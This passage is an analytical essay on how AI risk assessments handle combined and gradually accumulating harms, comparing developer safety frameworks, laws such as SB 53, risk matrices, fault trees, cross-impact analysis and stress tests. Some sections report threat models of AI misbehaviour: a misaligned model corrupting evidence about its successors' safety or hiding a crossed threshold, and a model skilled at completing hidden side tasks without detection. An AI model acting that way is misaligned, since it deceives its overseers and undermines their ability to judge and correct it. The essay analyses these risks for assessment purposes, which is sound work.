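He could strengthen the case by explaining what would stop such a regime from falling. Foreign armies ended the German dictatorship, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. If machines did the work of soldiers and police, mutiny would also be less of a threat. These are plausible reasons why a worldwide dictatorship might outlast earlier ones, but they are conjecture, and they don't show that it would last forever, because rulers die, allies quarrel and machines fail.

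Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that even someone who observed a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it was permanent. She therefore considers defining an existential catastrophe by how much an event reduces the expected value of the future. By that definition, a takeover could count as a catastrophe immediately if it was very likely to last. Anyone making the argument would then not have to prove that the takeover was permanent, but would still have to give a reason to think that it was very likely to last.

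For the same reason, Sienicki and Sienicki warn against concluding that a loss is permanent because a society missed a recovery date. If a society has not recovered after 50 years, researchers should report only that. To call the loss irreversible, they would have to identify what makes recovery impossible at any later time.

### What would count for and against the accumulative view

Kasirzadeh also answers a second objection, that her model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. If hundreds of small disruptions interact over decades, nobody may be able to track them. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because the world is complex. She adds that researchers can develop simulations, early warning signs and ways to monitor critical thresholds.

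The first half of this reply is sound, because a simple model of a paperclip machine is no use if the danger comes from somewhere else. The second half is a research plan, since Kasirzadeh leaves open where the thresholds are and says that researchers still have to build the models and check them against historical data. Until they do, people can use the hypothesis to identify what to worry about, but not to estimate how close a society is to collapse.

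The argument may also be hard to refute. If AI causes a series of crises, the argument will seem to be confirmed. If nothing much happens, its supporters can say that the harms are still building up. If governments respond to the warnings and prevent a disaster, nobody will know whether the warnings were right. Jedlička describes how a prediction can defeat itself in this way. And no observation can strictly disprove the claim that a catastrophe *could* happen gradually.

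*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains why slow harms are difficult to study even on a small scale. It mostly concerns repeated chatbot use. Unlike a single dangerous answer, which anyone can inspect, a gradual loss of independent judgment may leave no record. If somebody becomes lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be the cause, or the person may be using it because they are lonely. Averages can also mislead, since research found that social media use was associated with better moods in some teenagers and worse moods in others.

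Li and colleagues rightly argue that these difficulties are not evidence that a risk is absent, but neither are they evidence that it is present. More usefully, they insist that a study must name a specific bad outcome in advance, because not every change in people's behaviour is a harm. For whole societies, this means replacing "declining resilience" with something measurable, such as the number of days a region needs to restore power or reopen its hospitals.

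The hypothesis then has consequences that researchers can check:

| Subject | Evidence for the accumulative view | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Shocks of the same size take longer to repair as AI harms build up | Recovery takes the same time or less |
| Interaction | Places with several AI harms suffer much more than the sum of the separate effects | Interaction effects are close to zero or negative |
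| Correction | Protests and new laws come, but the harms keep growing | Harms shrink after people respond to them |
| Spread | Crises regularly cross into countries that had few AI problems of their own | Crises stay local |

Recovery times may be the most informative, because researchers can measure them long before anything collapses. In an invented example, two regions each have a large power cut in 2027 and restore normal services in four days. By 2032, the first has lost many jobs to AI and had several serious AI incidents, and its residents trust the authorities less, while the second has avoided most of this. Both then have another power cut of the same size. If the first region needs nine days to recover and the second still needs four, that supports the hypothesis. If both need nine, the cause is probably something they share, such as an ageing grid.

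Comparing one pair of regions would prove little, since they could differ in many other ways. Researchers would need dozens of comparable shocks and would have to decide beforehand which harms and delays to count. Supporters of the hypothesis should also say in advance what result would change their minds. For example, if they expect AI harms to make societies more fragile within ten years, a decade in which AI harms grow but recovery times stay stable should count against the hypothesis.

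## Whether current AI risk assessments miss combinations

Companies and governments can't wait for ten years of data on recovery times before they decide which AI models to release or allow. They rely partly on frontier safety frameworks, in which developers publish which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. They also rely on laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The frameworks served as a foundation for all three, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

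Such assessments can miss a combination for three reasons. Their list of risks may omit one of the two, or assessors may score both without asking how they affect each other. The harm may also come from many developers' models together, so no single developer can assess it.

### Which risks the documents list

Developers revise their frameworks often. Anthropic published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between September 2023 and July 2026. The table compares the latest version (2026) with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025), SB 53 (2025), and the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

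| Document | Risks it singles out | Relevance to combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Automated AI research could make "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly" |
| OpenAI's framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Tracks only harms that are immediate or beyond remedy |
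| EU code | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Includes the potential to set off other risks among the features of a systemic risk |
| SB 53 | Help with weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks and other serious crimes by unsupervised AI; AI that evades its developer's control | Covers only harm from a single incident |
| NIST framework | No fixed list; harm to people, organisations and ecosystems | Advises organisations to manage AI risks together with others, such as privacy and cybersecurity |

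The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar list to these, including harmful manipulation. So most of the documents cover autonomous AI and some cover persuasion, but none in the table sets a threshold for job displacement or concentration of power. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which an international group of experts wrote for governments, discusses labour markets and market concentration, but it summarises research and doesn't oblige anyone to act.

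These omissions are mostly deliberate. Anthropic writes that its policy is not meant to be comprehensive, and that its usage rules and societal impacts research address other concerns. OpenAI's criteria exclude slow harms that people could still repair. A developer can test whether its model helps somebody make a weapon, but it cannot test for unemployment, because that depends on what thousands of employers do with the model.

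SB 53 excludes gradual harm most clearly. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sixty separate AI cyberattacks on hospitals that each killed one person would not meet this definition, even though a single attack with the same death toll could. The definition therefore excludes the accumulation of small disruptions that Kasirzadeh describes until one of them is large enough to qualify by itself.

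### Interactions in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's policy addresses some interactions, most of them under automated research. A model reaches the policy's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. If training normally became 9 times as effective in a year, it would instead become about 81 times as effective.

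At that speed, AI could reach the thresholds for weapons and sabotage at nearly the same time. Automated research would be a shared cause of these threats and would leave less time to prepare for them. Anthropic is also concerned that rapid progress in other fields, such as energy, robotics and weapons development, could disrupt the global balance of power. This is the closest the four thresholds come to covering concentration of power, but for now the company tests only for automated AI research.

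A second interaction is that misalignment could invalidate the assessment of all the other risks. Anthropic warns that a misaligned model used inside an AI company could manipulate how its successors are trained and the evidence used to judge whether they are safe. Once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, the company recommends considering that much of the key evidence may be suspect. For example, a model that helped run the biology tests might hide that its successor had crossed the threshold.

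The policy also addresses misuse of a model by people inside the company. Anthropic recommends that, once research is automated, safeguards work even against the employees with the most access, "up to and including the company’s CEO". That covers much of the scenario from *AI Behind Closed Doors*, in which an executive secretly uses the company's best model to gain power. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if competitors don't.

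All of these interactions begin inside an AI company or with someone who uses its models, and none involves unemployment, elections or public trust. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which is broad enough to include a combination of slower harms, but none of the four thresholds would detect one.

Anthropic's regular risk reports have to include an overall assessment as well as one for each threat. The requirement for an overall assessment is one sentence long and doesn't specify a method. The company could comply by estimating how the threats interact, or just by noting that each one poses a low risk.

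### When every rating is low

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, has a separate verdict for each threat:

| Threat | Verdict in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Help with known chemical and biological weapons | Risk low, "but still not negligible" |
| Help with new chemical and biological weapons | Threshold not reached |
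| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Risk low, previously very low |
| Automated AI research | Risk low, threshold not reached |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, follows the same pattern. Both leave the broader assessment to the risk reports. The most recent, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also assesses threats one at a time, and the overall assessment in its misalignment chapter covers only misalignment.

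Several low risks can add up to one that is not low. Suppose "low" means a 1% chance of a catastrophe per year. If the four threats are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. If the company would take emergency measures only at a risk of 3% or more, no single threat would trigger them, even though the combined risk is above 3%.

The result also depends on how finely the assessors divide the risks. Ten independent ways to cause the same kind of disaster, each with a 1% chance, look harmless when scored separately, but their combined chance is 9.6%. A company could therefore lower all its scores by splitting its categories, without making anything safer. This could happen unintentionally, because specialists naturally break a problem into smaller parts as they learn more about it.

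If the risks share a cause, they will also coincide more often than separate scores suggest. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that two of Anthropic's ratings rose together in August 2026, though neither went above "low". One was for misalignment, and Anthropic attributes that rise to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The other was for known chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters against bioweapon requests had been off for eleven months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors.

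In both cases, Anthropic later found that its controls had been weaker than it had thought. The two problems may have had nothing else in common. But if they shared a cause, such as too few people checking whether safeguards worked, then other ratings that rely on the same checks should have become less certain too. An assessor who updates each rating separately has no reason to look for a shared cause.

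Relying on one safeguard against several risks creates a similar problem. Anthropic plans to collect records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or models, and faulty training data. This is efficient, but if the search fails, protection against all three weakens at once. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at completing hidden side tasks undetected. The company considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, but does not think it raises the misalignment risk above the August rating.

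*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) criticises AI risk assessments more generally for testing selectively and not documenting their assumptions. If an assumption about a model's behaviour or a safeguard is wrong, the whole assessment may be invalid. The region's officials in the earlier examples scored job displacement without documenting their assumption that parliament would pay for retraining. Writing that assumption next to the score would not correct it, but readers would know which other row to check.

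### How risk matrices get the order wrong

Risk matrices, which sort risks into categories by probability and severity, can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one even when the two don't interact, as Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

This invented example is based on one of Cox's. A matrix separates low from high probability at 50% and low from high losses at $50 million. A risk gets a high rating if both its probability and its losses are high, a medium rating if only one is, and a low rating if neither is.

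| Risk | Probability | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and expensive | 10% | $65 million | Medium | $6.5 million |
| In between | 40% | $35 million | Low | $14 million |
| Frequent and cheap | 60% | $15 million | Medium | $9 million |

The risk with the lowest rating has the highest expected loss. For all three risks, the probability in per cent and the loss in millions of dollars add up to 75. Among all risks that fit this pattern, those rated medium have an expected loss below $12.5 million, and those rated low have one above it. The matrix therefore always ranks a medium risk and a low risk from this group in the wrong order, while a coin flip would rank them correctly half of the time.

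The problem Cox identified is especially serious when rarer risks are more severe, because a high rating for severity then tends to come with a low rating for likelihood. Lists of AI risks often follow this pattern. Lost office work is likely and often repairable, while a takeover by autonomous AI is unlikely but could be permanent. Using more rating categories would reduce the errors but not eliminate them, because each category still treats different values as equal.

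This fault applies to the region's list and the many risk registers like it. Frontier safety frameworks mostly avoid the fault because they compare a capability with a threshold instead of multiplying two ratings.

Even perfect estimates of each separate harm can lead to the wrong priorities if the harms interact. In the earlier example, A and B would do 10 and 15 units of harm alone, but preventing A avoided 25 units and preventing B avoided 30. Suppose a third harm, C, would do 20 units and doesn't interact with the others. Ranking the harms by their separate sizes puts C first, but if all three are about to happen, C should come last because preventing it avoids the least harm.

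### Risks from many developers at once

A developer can't detect some combinations by examining only its own models, however carefully it does so. Anthropic accepts that the total risk depends on what many companies do. In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because less careful developers might overtake one that paused alone.

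The way a company counts its own contribution therefore matters. Suppose six companies offer models that would each give an attacker the same help, and the attacker needs only one. If any company withdrew its model, the attacker would use another. Each company could therefore correctly conclude that its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what exists anyway, is zero, although the six together are responsible for all of the risk.

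Anthropic has some protection against this reasoning. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must approve any risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes the August report's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

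These rules cover how a company should respond to its competitors, but they can't give it the data for a joint assessment. A developer knows how many firms buy its models, but not how many people lost their jobs because those firms also bought a rival's product, or whether the same people now get their news from a third company's chatbot. It may also have no legal right to its rivals' internal test results. Only a government or another body with access to all this information could combine it.

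Small risks also add up across the industry. If six developers each faced four threats, all independent and each with a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 21%, even though each company could truthfully report a total below 4%. The threats would not be independent in practice, since competitors use similar methods and face similar attackers, so the 21% only illustrates that the industry's total risk can be much higher than any single company's.

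### The risk fragmentation problem

Kasirzadeh calls the broader weakness the risk fragmentation problem. Some researchers and regulators deal with social and ethical risks, such as discrimination and lost privacy, while others deal with catastrophic, extreme or existential risks. Each group has its own vocabulary and methods. She argues that even together, these approaches leave blind spots in which risks can accumulate unnoticed. For example, assessments of immediate harms rarely connect with analyses of how the same harms might affect society over time.

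She attributes some of this to differences between traditions of risk governance. One tradition, common in American agencies between the 1960s and the 1980s, relies on quantitative cost-benefit analysis, which is poorly suited to harms that are hard to measure. Another gives the public a say in decisions and allows precautions before the science is certain. In a third, a central regulator scores firms or activities for risk and inspects those with the highest scores. The EU AI Act descends from this approach. The fourth is enterprise risk management, in which companies organise their own assessments. It includes the NIST framework and the developers' safety frameworks.

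That classification helps explain why company documents omit so much. Enterprise risk management developed to help an organisation deal with its own risks and avoid liability. A rise in unemployment or a loss of public trust may harm everyone without making any particular company liable.

Anthropic's documents partly support Kasirzadeh's diagnosis. Anthropic studies social impacts in separate research, and its rules for complying with SB 53 and the EU code are in a separate framework from its policy on catastrophic risk. But separate documents can still cover all the risks between them, just as a city can have separate water and electricity departments as long as someone checks that the water pumps have backup power. To show that fragmentation leaves a dangerous gap, Kasirzadeh would need an example of a harm that grew because two groups of assessors each thought it was the other's job. She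 identifies places where this could happen but doesn't give an example of it happening.

Different terms can be useful. A privacy regulator and a biologist who studies weapons need different evidence, and a common scale might hide how uncertain the biologist is. It may be better to let specialists keep working as they do and make somebody responsible for studying the connections between their subjects.

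### In defence of separate thresholds

When a company sets a narrow threshold, outsiders can dispute whether its models have reached it. METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models, did this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). With access to unpublished data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already reached the early warning threshold for automated research. If Anthropic had promised only to watch for declining social resilience, METR could hardly have judged whether the company had kept its promise.

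This kind of review can also cover one threat at a time. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a single section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic's policy lets it divide a risk report among reviewers by expertise, which makes criticism of each section better informed. But the reviewers may all do their work well without anyone examining how the sections fit together.

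Even small failures are easy to identify when the rules are specific. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. A more serious example is that the bioweapon filters had been off, which took far too long to discover. But because the filters were a named safeguard against a named threat, their absence was plainly a failure, and it led Anthropic to revise an earlier verdict.

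Thresholds can also trigger action and make somebody responsible for it. Anthropic can't be certain that Mythos 5.1 could significantly help a person with basic training make a known weapon, but it treats the model as if it could. It therefore uses filters, restricts who can bypass them and protects the model from theft. A designated officer oversees the policy and, with the chief executive, approves each risk report. A committee responsible for how all the risks interact might write better reports but bring about less change.

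The trigger has become weaker, though. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The current version makes firm commitments to delay mainly for cases where Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, and otherwise leaves more to the company's judgment.

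Some tests of a single threat cover several capabilities together. For its biology assessment, Anthropic has experts plan a complete attack with the model, because somebody who gets only one step right can't do much damage. The experts judge the model's help with both logistics and science, and an automated test checks whether the model can evade DNA sellers' screening. A harmful interaction between scientific knowledge, planning and evasion could show up in this assessment, even though the result goes into one row.

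Another test combines autonomous AI with persuasion by measuring how well a model can plan and carry out a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the targets were simulated people. The test still examines this combination more directly than anything in the literature on how the four trends affect one another, although it measures only what a model can do and not what happens to voters.

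Such tests work because one attacker or one AI system carries out all of the steps. They can't cover a case where one company's model replaces a worker and another company's model persuades that worker to vote for a demagogue, because neither model does anything a dangerous-capability test would flag.

It is already becoming harder to judge whether a model has crossed a single threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. By August, its best tests of this ability had become too easy, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. If experts can't agree whether one model can speed up research, they are unlikely to agree on a threshold for the joint effect of research, unemployment and distrust. That is a good reason to keep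 the separate thresholds, but not to assume that the combination adds no further risk.

### National and global risk assessments

Governments are better placed than developers to assess combinations, because they are responsible for hospitals and elections as well as AI. Britain's *National Risk Register*, the public version of a classified assessment, covers dangers as different as floods, cyberattacks and pandemics. For most of these, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, estimate its likelihood and impact, and place it in a matrix with five levels for each.

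The register therefore covers many of the risks that a developer omits, but it places each one in the matrix separately. It treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that makes other dangers more likely or more serious, and it leaves chronic risks out of the matrix. Officials thus recognise AI as a possible shared cause of several risks but do not score it as one.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in 2024, criticised the British assessments for relying too much on a single scenario, a flu pandemic, and for paying too little attention to how risks are connected. The register listed a pandemic among the most serious risks, but officials had not sufficiently examined how the disease and the measures against it would affect schools, businesses and other healthcare at the same time.

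For its *Global Risks Report*, the World Economic Forum asks hundreds of experts from business, government and research which risks are likely to trigger which others, and draws their answers as a network. The risks include misinformation, unemployment, inequality and harmful effects of AI, so the network can show links that no developer's framework contains. In the 2025 edition, inequality was the most connected risk.

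| Type of assessment | Covers jobs and power | Covers links between risks | Leads to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety framework | No, or only indirectly | A few, mainly within AI development | Yes, by the developer |
| Britain's register | Partly | Some in the text, but not in the scores | Yes, through emergency planning |
| World Economic Forum's map | Yes | Yes, according to surveyed experts | Not directly |

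A line on this map means that many respondents believe one risk can lead to another, but the link may be weak or not exist. If experts read the same newspapers, a much-discussed link may get more votes than an important but obscure one. The map also can't show whether an interaction is positive or negative in the formula's sense, because nobody asks respondents how much harm each risk would do alone. The map can suggest which pairs to investigate, but treating its lines as measurements would repeat the mistake of treating a severity of 4 as a quantity.

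### How far the criticism holds

Some AI risk assessors do consider interactions between risks. Anthropic considers several, including the most important one inside an AI company, where a model could corrupt the evidence about its own successors. The criticism that assessors ignore interactions is more convincing for harms that arise through effects on society. A developer has neither the data nor the authority to assess these harms, and governments that have the authority mostly still score each risk separately.

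The overall verdicts are also open to criticism. A company that publishes one should explain whether it added the separate risks, took the highest or relied on general judgment, because these methods can lead to different decisions. If four risks are 1% each, the highest is 1% and the sum is 4%.

None of this proves that the missing interactions are large. Even incomplete assessments would lead to the right decisions if most interaction effects were close to zero. A government could cheaply check whether this is likely by taking the two or three pairs of risks with the best evidence, such as job losses and voting, and asking the officials responsible for each risk what they assume about the other. If the region's labour department expects parliament to fund retraining while its election office expects a deadlocked parliament, the officials have found a combination that neither of their scores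 accounts for.

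## Methods for assessing several risks together

Asking two departments what they assume about each other is easy for one pair of risks, but the number of combinations grows quickly as risks are added. The four AI trends form 6 pairs and 4 groups of three, while a register of 24 risks has 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three. A team that spent an hour on each would need about seven weeks for the pairs and another year for the groups of three.

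The number of combinations grows even faster when risks have more than two possible outcomes. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, point out that ten factors with five possible outcomes each produce almost 10 million combinations. Companies and governments often work out only four to eight scenarios.

Assessors therefore have to leave out nearly everything, and the choice matters. Simpson and colleagues write that analysts tend to study one sector at a time for convenience. Models that cover only food production can then misjudge where a climate risk is greatest, how large it is and even whether it is rising or falling. Each of the main methods has its own gaps:

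| Method | What assessors need | What they mostly leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Records of past failures | Gradual change and feedback |
| Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | Experts and access to the AI system | Most groups of three or more factors |
| Pathway model | A detailed causal story | Probabilities |
| Cross-impact analysis | A probability for each event and a judgment for each pair | Effects that need three or more events |
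| System dynamics model | Rates and delays | Sudden, one-off events |
| Stress test | A severe scenario and figures on capacity | All other scenarios |

### Fault trees with common causes

To draw a fault tree, an engineer starts with an unwanted event, such as a reactor losing all power, and works back to its causes. The engineer notes whether one cause is enough or several must occur together, gives each cause a probability, and calculates the probability of the event.

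The simplest version treats the causes as independent. To correct this, engineers add a common-cause term for events that disable several components at once. If p is the probability that one of two identical generators fails when needed, and β is the share of failures with a common cause, then approximately:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two generators each fail 1% of the time and that a tenth of these failures have a common cause that disables every generator. The chance that both fail is about 0.108%, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent. Adding a third generator would lower the chance that all of them fail only to about 0.100%, compared with 0.0001% if their failures were independent.

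Pumps and generators fail often enough for engineers to use failure records to estimate β, the share of failures that have a common cause. Meltdowns are too rare for engineers to check the estimated meltdown risk in the same way. A common-cause term also covers only the causes that somebody includes, and the analysis for Fukushima left out the tsunami.

The region could use the same formula if its retraining programme and its AI incident team both depended on parliament passing a budget. But it has no failure records for either, so β would be a guess. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of methods from other industries, also criticises fault trees for reducing interactions to yes-or-no events in straight causal chains. A generator either starts or doesn't, but trust in government can fall by any amount, and the fall can feed back into its own causes.

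### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Fault trees are one tool of probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent during the Apollo space programme and then spread to nuclear power and other industries. Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted it to AI in the form of a workbook. Assessors use it roughly as follows:

1. They go through a list of the AI system's aspects. These are its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could harm.
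2. For each aspect, they imagine it at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and consider what harm would become possible.
3. They describe a chain of steps from the aspect to the harm and estimate the probability of each step, given the previous ones.
4. They put the outcome into one of six bands for severity and one of nine for likelihood.
5. In the more thorough versions, they also examine pairs of aspects. They look for combinations that open a new route to harm, make a known one worse or change its nature.

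Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to consider only the groups of three they already know or can think of, because there are too many to go through them all. One example is an AI system that combines strong logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network.

The list includes parts of society, so an assessor could pair people's economic opportunities with a society's shared knowledge, which is close to pairing job displacement with persuasion. But each assessment covers one AI system. Wisakanto and colleagues consider it crucial for future research to develop better methods for assessing failures that are correlated across several systems.

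The bands are also too wide to show many interactions. The highest likelihood band runs from odds of 1:10 to 1:1, so an interaction that tripled a probability from 12% to 36% would not change the rating. The summary reports only the highest risk level among the scenarios, so ten scenarios at that level look the same as one. Readers have to consult a separate table to see how many scenarios are at each level.

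Wisakanto and colleagues revised the method after feedback from risk experts, but the workbook was still in initial user testing when they published it. They acknowledge that estimates for unprecedented events are hard to validate and that another team might not reproduce them exactly. For now, the workbook is useful mainly because it requires assessors to record their assumptions, which lets others dispute them.

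### Pathway models

A pathway model describes how a danger turns into harm without calculating how likely that is. Chin builds such models for six catastrophic AI risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Each pathway includes a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, these are an AI model with dangerous knowledge, the release of a pathogen, and mass injury and death. A flowchart shows the steps between them, so readers can see where someone could interrupt the chain.

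Chin models each risk separately, but an assessor could compare two flowcharts to look for shared steps. For example, if the pathways for cyberattacks and for gradual loss of control both included a shortage of skilled staff, hiring more staff would help with both.

A group can find such links through causal mapping, which involves listing events, drawing arrows between those that influence each other and looking for loops. Koessler and Schuett recommend it because it takes little time and reveals interactions that people would otherwise miss. But like the lines on the World Economic Forum's map, the arrows don't measure how strong a link is.

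### Cross-impact analysis

In cross-impact analysis, experts judge how much one event changes the probability of another. The method began as a card game that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1960s for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. Each card described a possible event and its probability. Players rolled a die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, the back of the card showed how the probabilities of other events changed.

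Modern versions replace the cards with a matrix that has every event on both axes. Some express the links as multipliers. As Roponen and Salo explain in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, the multiplier for events a and b is:

C = P(a given b) / P(a)

A multiplier of 2 means *a* is twice as likely as usual if *b* happens, and a multiplier of 1 means the two are independent. One reason to ask for multipliers is that people seem to judge relative sizes better than absolute ones.

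The four trends can serve as an example. All of the following numbers are invented. Experts start with the probabilities in the third column, which refer to the region's next five years:

| Trend | Event | Starting probability | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job displacement | A fifth of office jobs disappear | 20% | 50% |
| Concentration of power | AI firms block a tax on their profits | 20% | 31% |
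| Persuasion | Covert chatbot messages decide a vote | 10% | 13% |
| Autonomous AI | An AI agent shuts down a public service | 5% | 5% |

The experts then judge two links. If the jobs disappear, they think the firms have a 50% chance of blocking the tax, a multiplier of 2.5. To keep the overall chance of blocking at 20%, the chance must be 12.5% if the jobs don't disappear. If the firms block the tax, the experts put the chance that covert messages decide a vote at 30%, a multiplier of 3. To keep the overall chance of that at 10%, it must be 5% if the firms don't block the tax.

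Now a more capable AI model comes out, and the experts raise the chance of large job losses from 20% to 50%. The change passes through the two links:

- Blocked tax: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 12.5% = 31.25%
- Covert persuasion: 0.3125 × 30% + 0.6875 × 5% = 12.8%

This assumes that job losses affect persuasion only through the blocked tax. The probability for autonomous AI stays at 5% because the experts did not assess any links to it, and the calculation treats unassessed links as absent.

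An increase of 30 percentage points in the first event has become an increase of less than 3 points in the third. That result depends heavily on the second link:

| Judged chance of covert persuasion if firms block the tax | Implied chance if they don't | Result after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 5% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 0% | 15.6% |
| 60% | −2.5% | Impossible |

Changing this judgment from 30% to 50% doubles the increase, and changing it to 10% removes it. An expert who answered 60% would contradict the starting probabilities, because covert persuasion would then need a negative probability whenever the firms failed. Such contradictions are easy to miss in a matrix with hundreds of entries. In *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, Jackson and Lawton (1976) set out which combinations of probabilities are possible, and already had misgivings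 about how people used the method.

The multipliers also cannot simply be multiplied together. Job losses raise the chance of covert persuasion from 10% to 17.5%, not to the 75% that multiplying by 7.5 (2.5 × 3) would give. This is because the firms might fail to block the tax even if the jobs disappear, and covert persuasion might succeed even if the firms fail.

A multiplier does not show what causes what, either. Harms A and B from the earlier example have a multiplier of 3.56 only because they share a cause, so preventing A would not make B any less likely. A multiplier also does not show how much worse two harms are together, so an assessor needs separate estimates of the damage.

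Some versions avoid probabilities. In cross-impact balances, experts rate each influence from −3 to 3, and software selects the scenarios in which all outcomes fit together. In one published example, only 3 of 324 scenarios passed. Salo and colleagues consider this risky for safety decisions, because the rejected scenarios may still be possible and dangerous. They propose calculating the highest and lowest overall risk compatible with all the experts' judgments. The range may be wide, but it shows how much uncertainty those judgments leave.

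### System dynamics models

Cross-impact analysis mostly leaves out how long an effect takes, but system dynamics models can include it. They represent a problem as stocks, such as the number of unemployed people, and flows, such as layoffs and hiring. The modeller writes an equation for each flow, and a computer calculates how the stocks change over time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in the region lose office jobs every year and that a retraining programme helps 40% of the unemployed find work each year. Unemployment settles at 2,500. AI firms then persuade parliament to cut the programme, and only 20% find work each year. Unemployment rises to 3,000 after one year and eventually doubles to 5,000. An official who judged the cut by its first year would see only a fifth of the eventual increase.

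Such models suit feedback loops particularly well, because the gain of a loop can change during the simulation. But every equation requires numbers, and a modeller who can adjust many of them can make almost any model match the past. A better test is to fit the model to data from one period and compare its predictions with data from a later one.

Checking a system dynamics model against later data may not show whether its long-term projections are right. The best-known such model, from the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, produced scenarios in which industry and population collapse during the 21st century. Later data have matched some of its scenarios fairly well, but the scenarios differ little in their early decades, so the match is weak evidence for a collapse.

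### Stress tests

Bank regulators used stress tests much more after the 2008 financial crisis. They describe a severe scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and calculate whether each bank would still have enough capital. The scenario contains several shocks at once, so the result reflects at least some of their combined effect. Regulators can run the test without estimating how likely the scenario is.

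A government could test its response capacity in the same way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the region has an emergency reserve of $100 million. A wave of job losses would cost $60 million, an AI failure in its hospitals $30 million, and a rerun of a manipulated referendum $20 million. The region can afford any two, but not all three. If every department works through the same scenario for the same month, officials may also find that two emergency plans rely on the same ten computer experts.

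Bank stress tests can be compared with what later happened to the banks, and the comparison is not entirely reassuring. Passing a test is evidence only about the scenario and resources that the test covers. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed the European stress test of July 2011 but needed a government rescue that October. The test had concentrated on capital, while Dexia's immediate problem was that it could no longer borrow enough.

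Regulators can assess several risks together with a reverse stress test, in which they start from a failure and look for the mildest combination of shocks that would cause it. This is probably the most useful method available to a government with little data on AI, because it relies on facts about money and staff that officials can check today.

### How well experts judge interactions

All of these methods rely on expert judgment when data are missing, but researchers have rarely checked judgments of interactions against outcomes. Koessler and Schuett found theoretical arguments for the accuracy of cross-impact analysis but no empirical studies.

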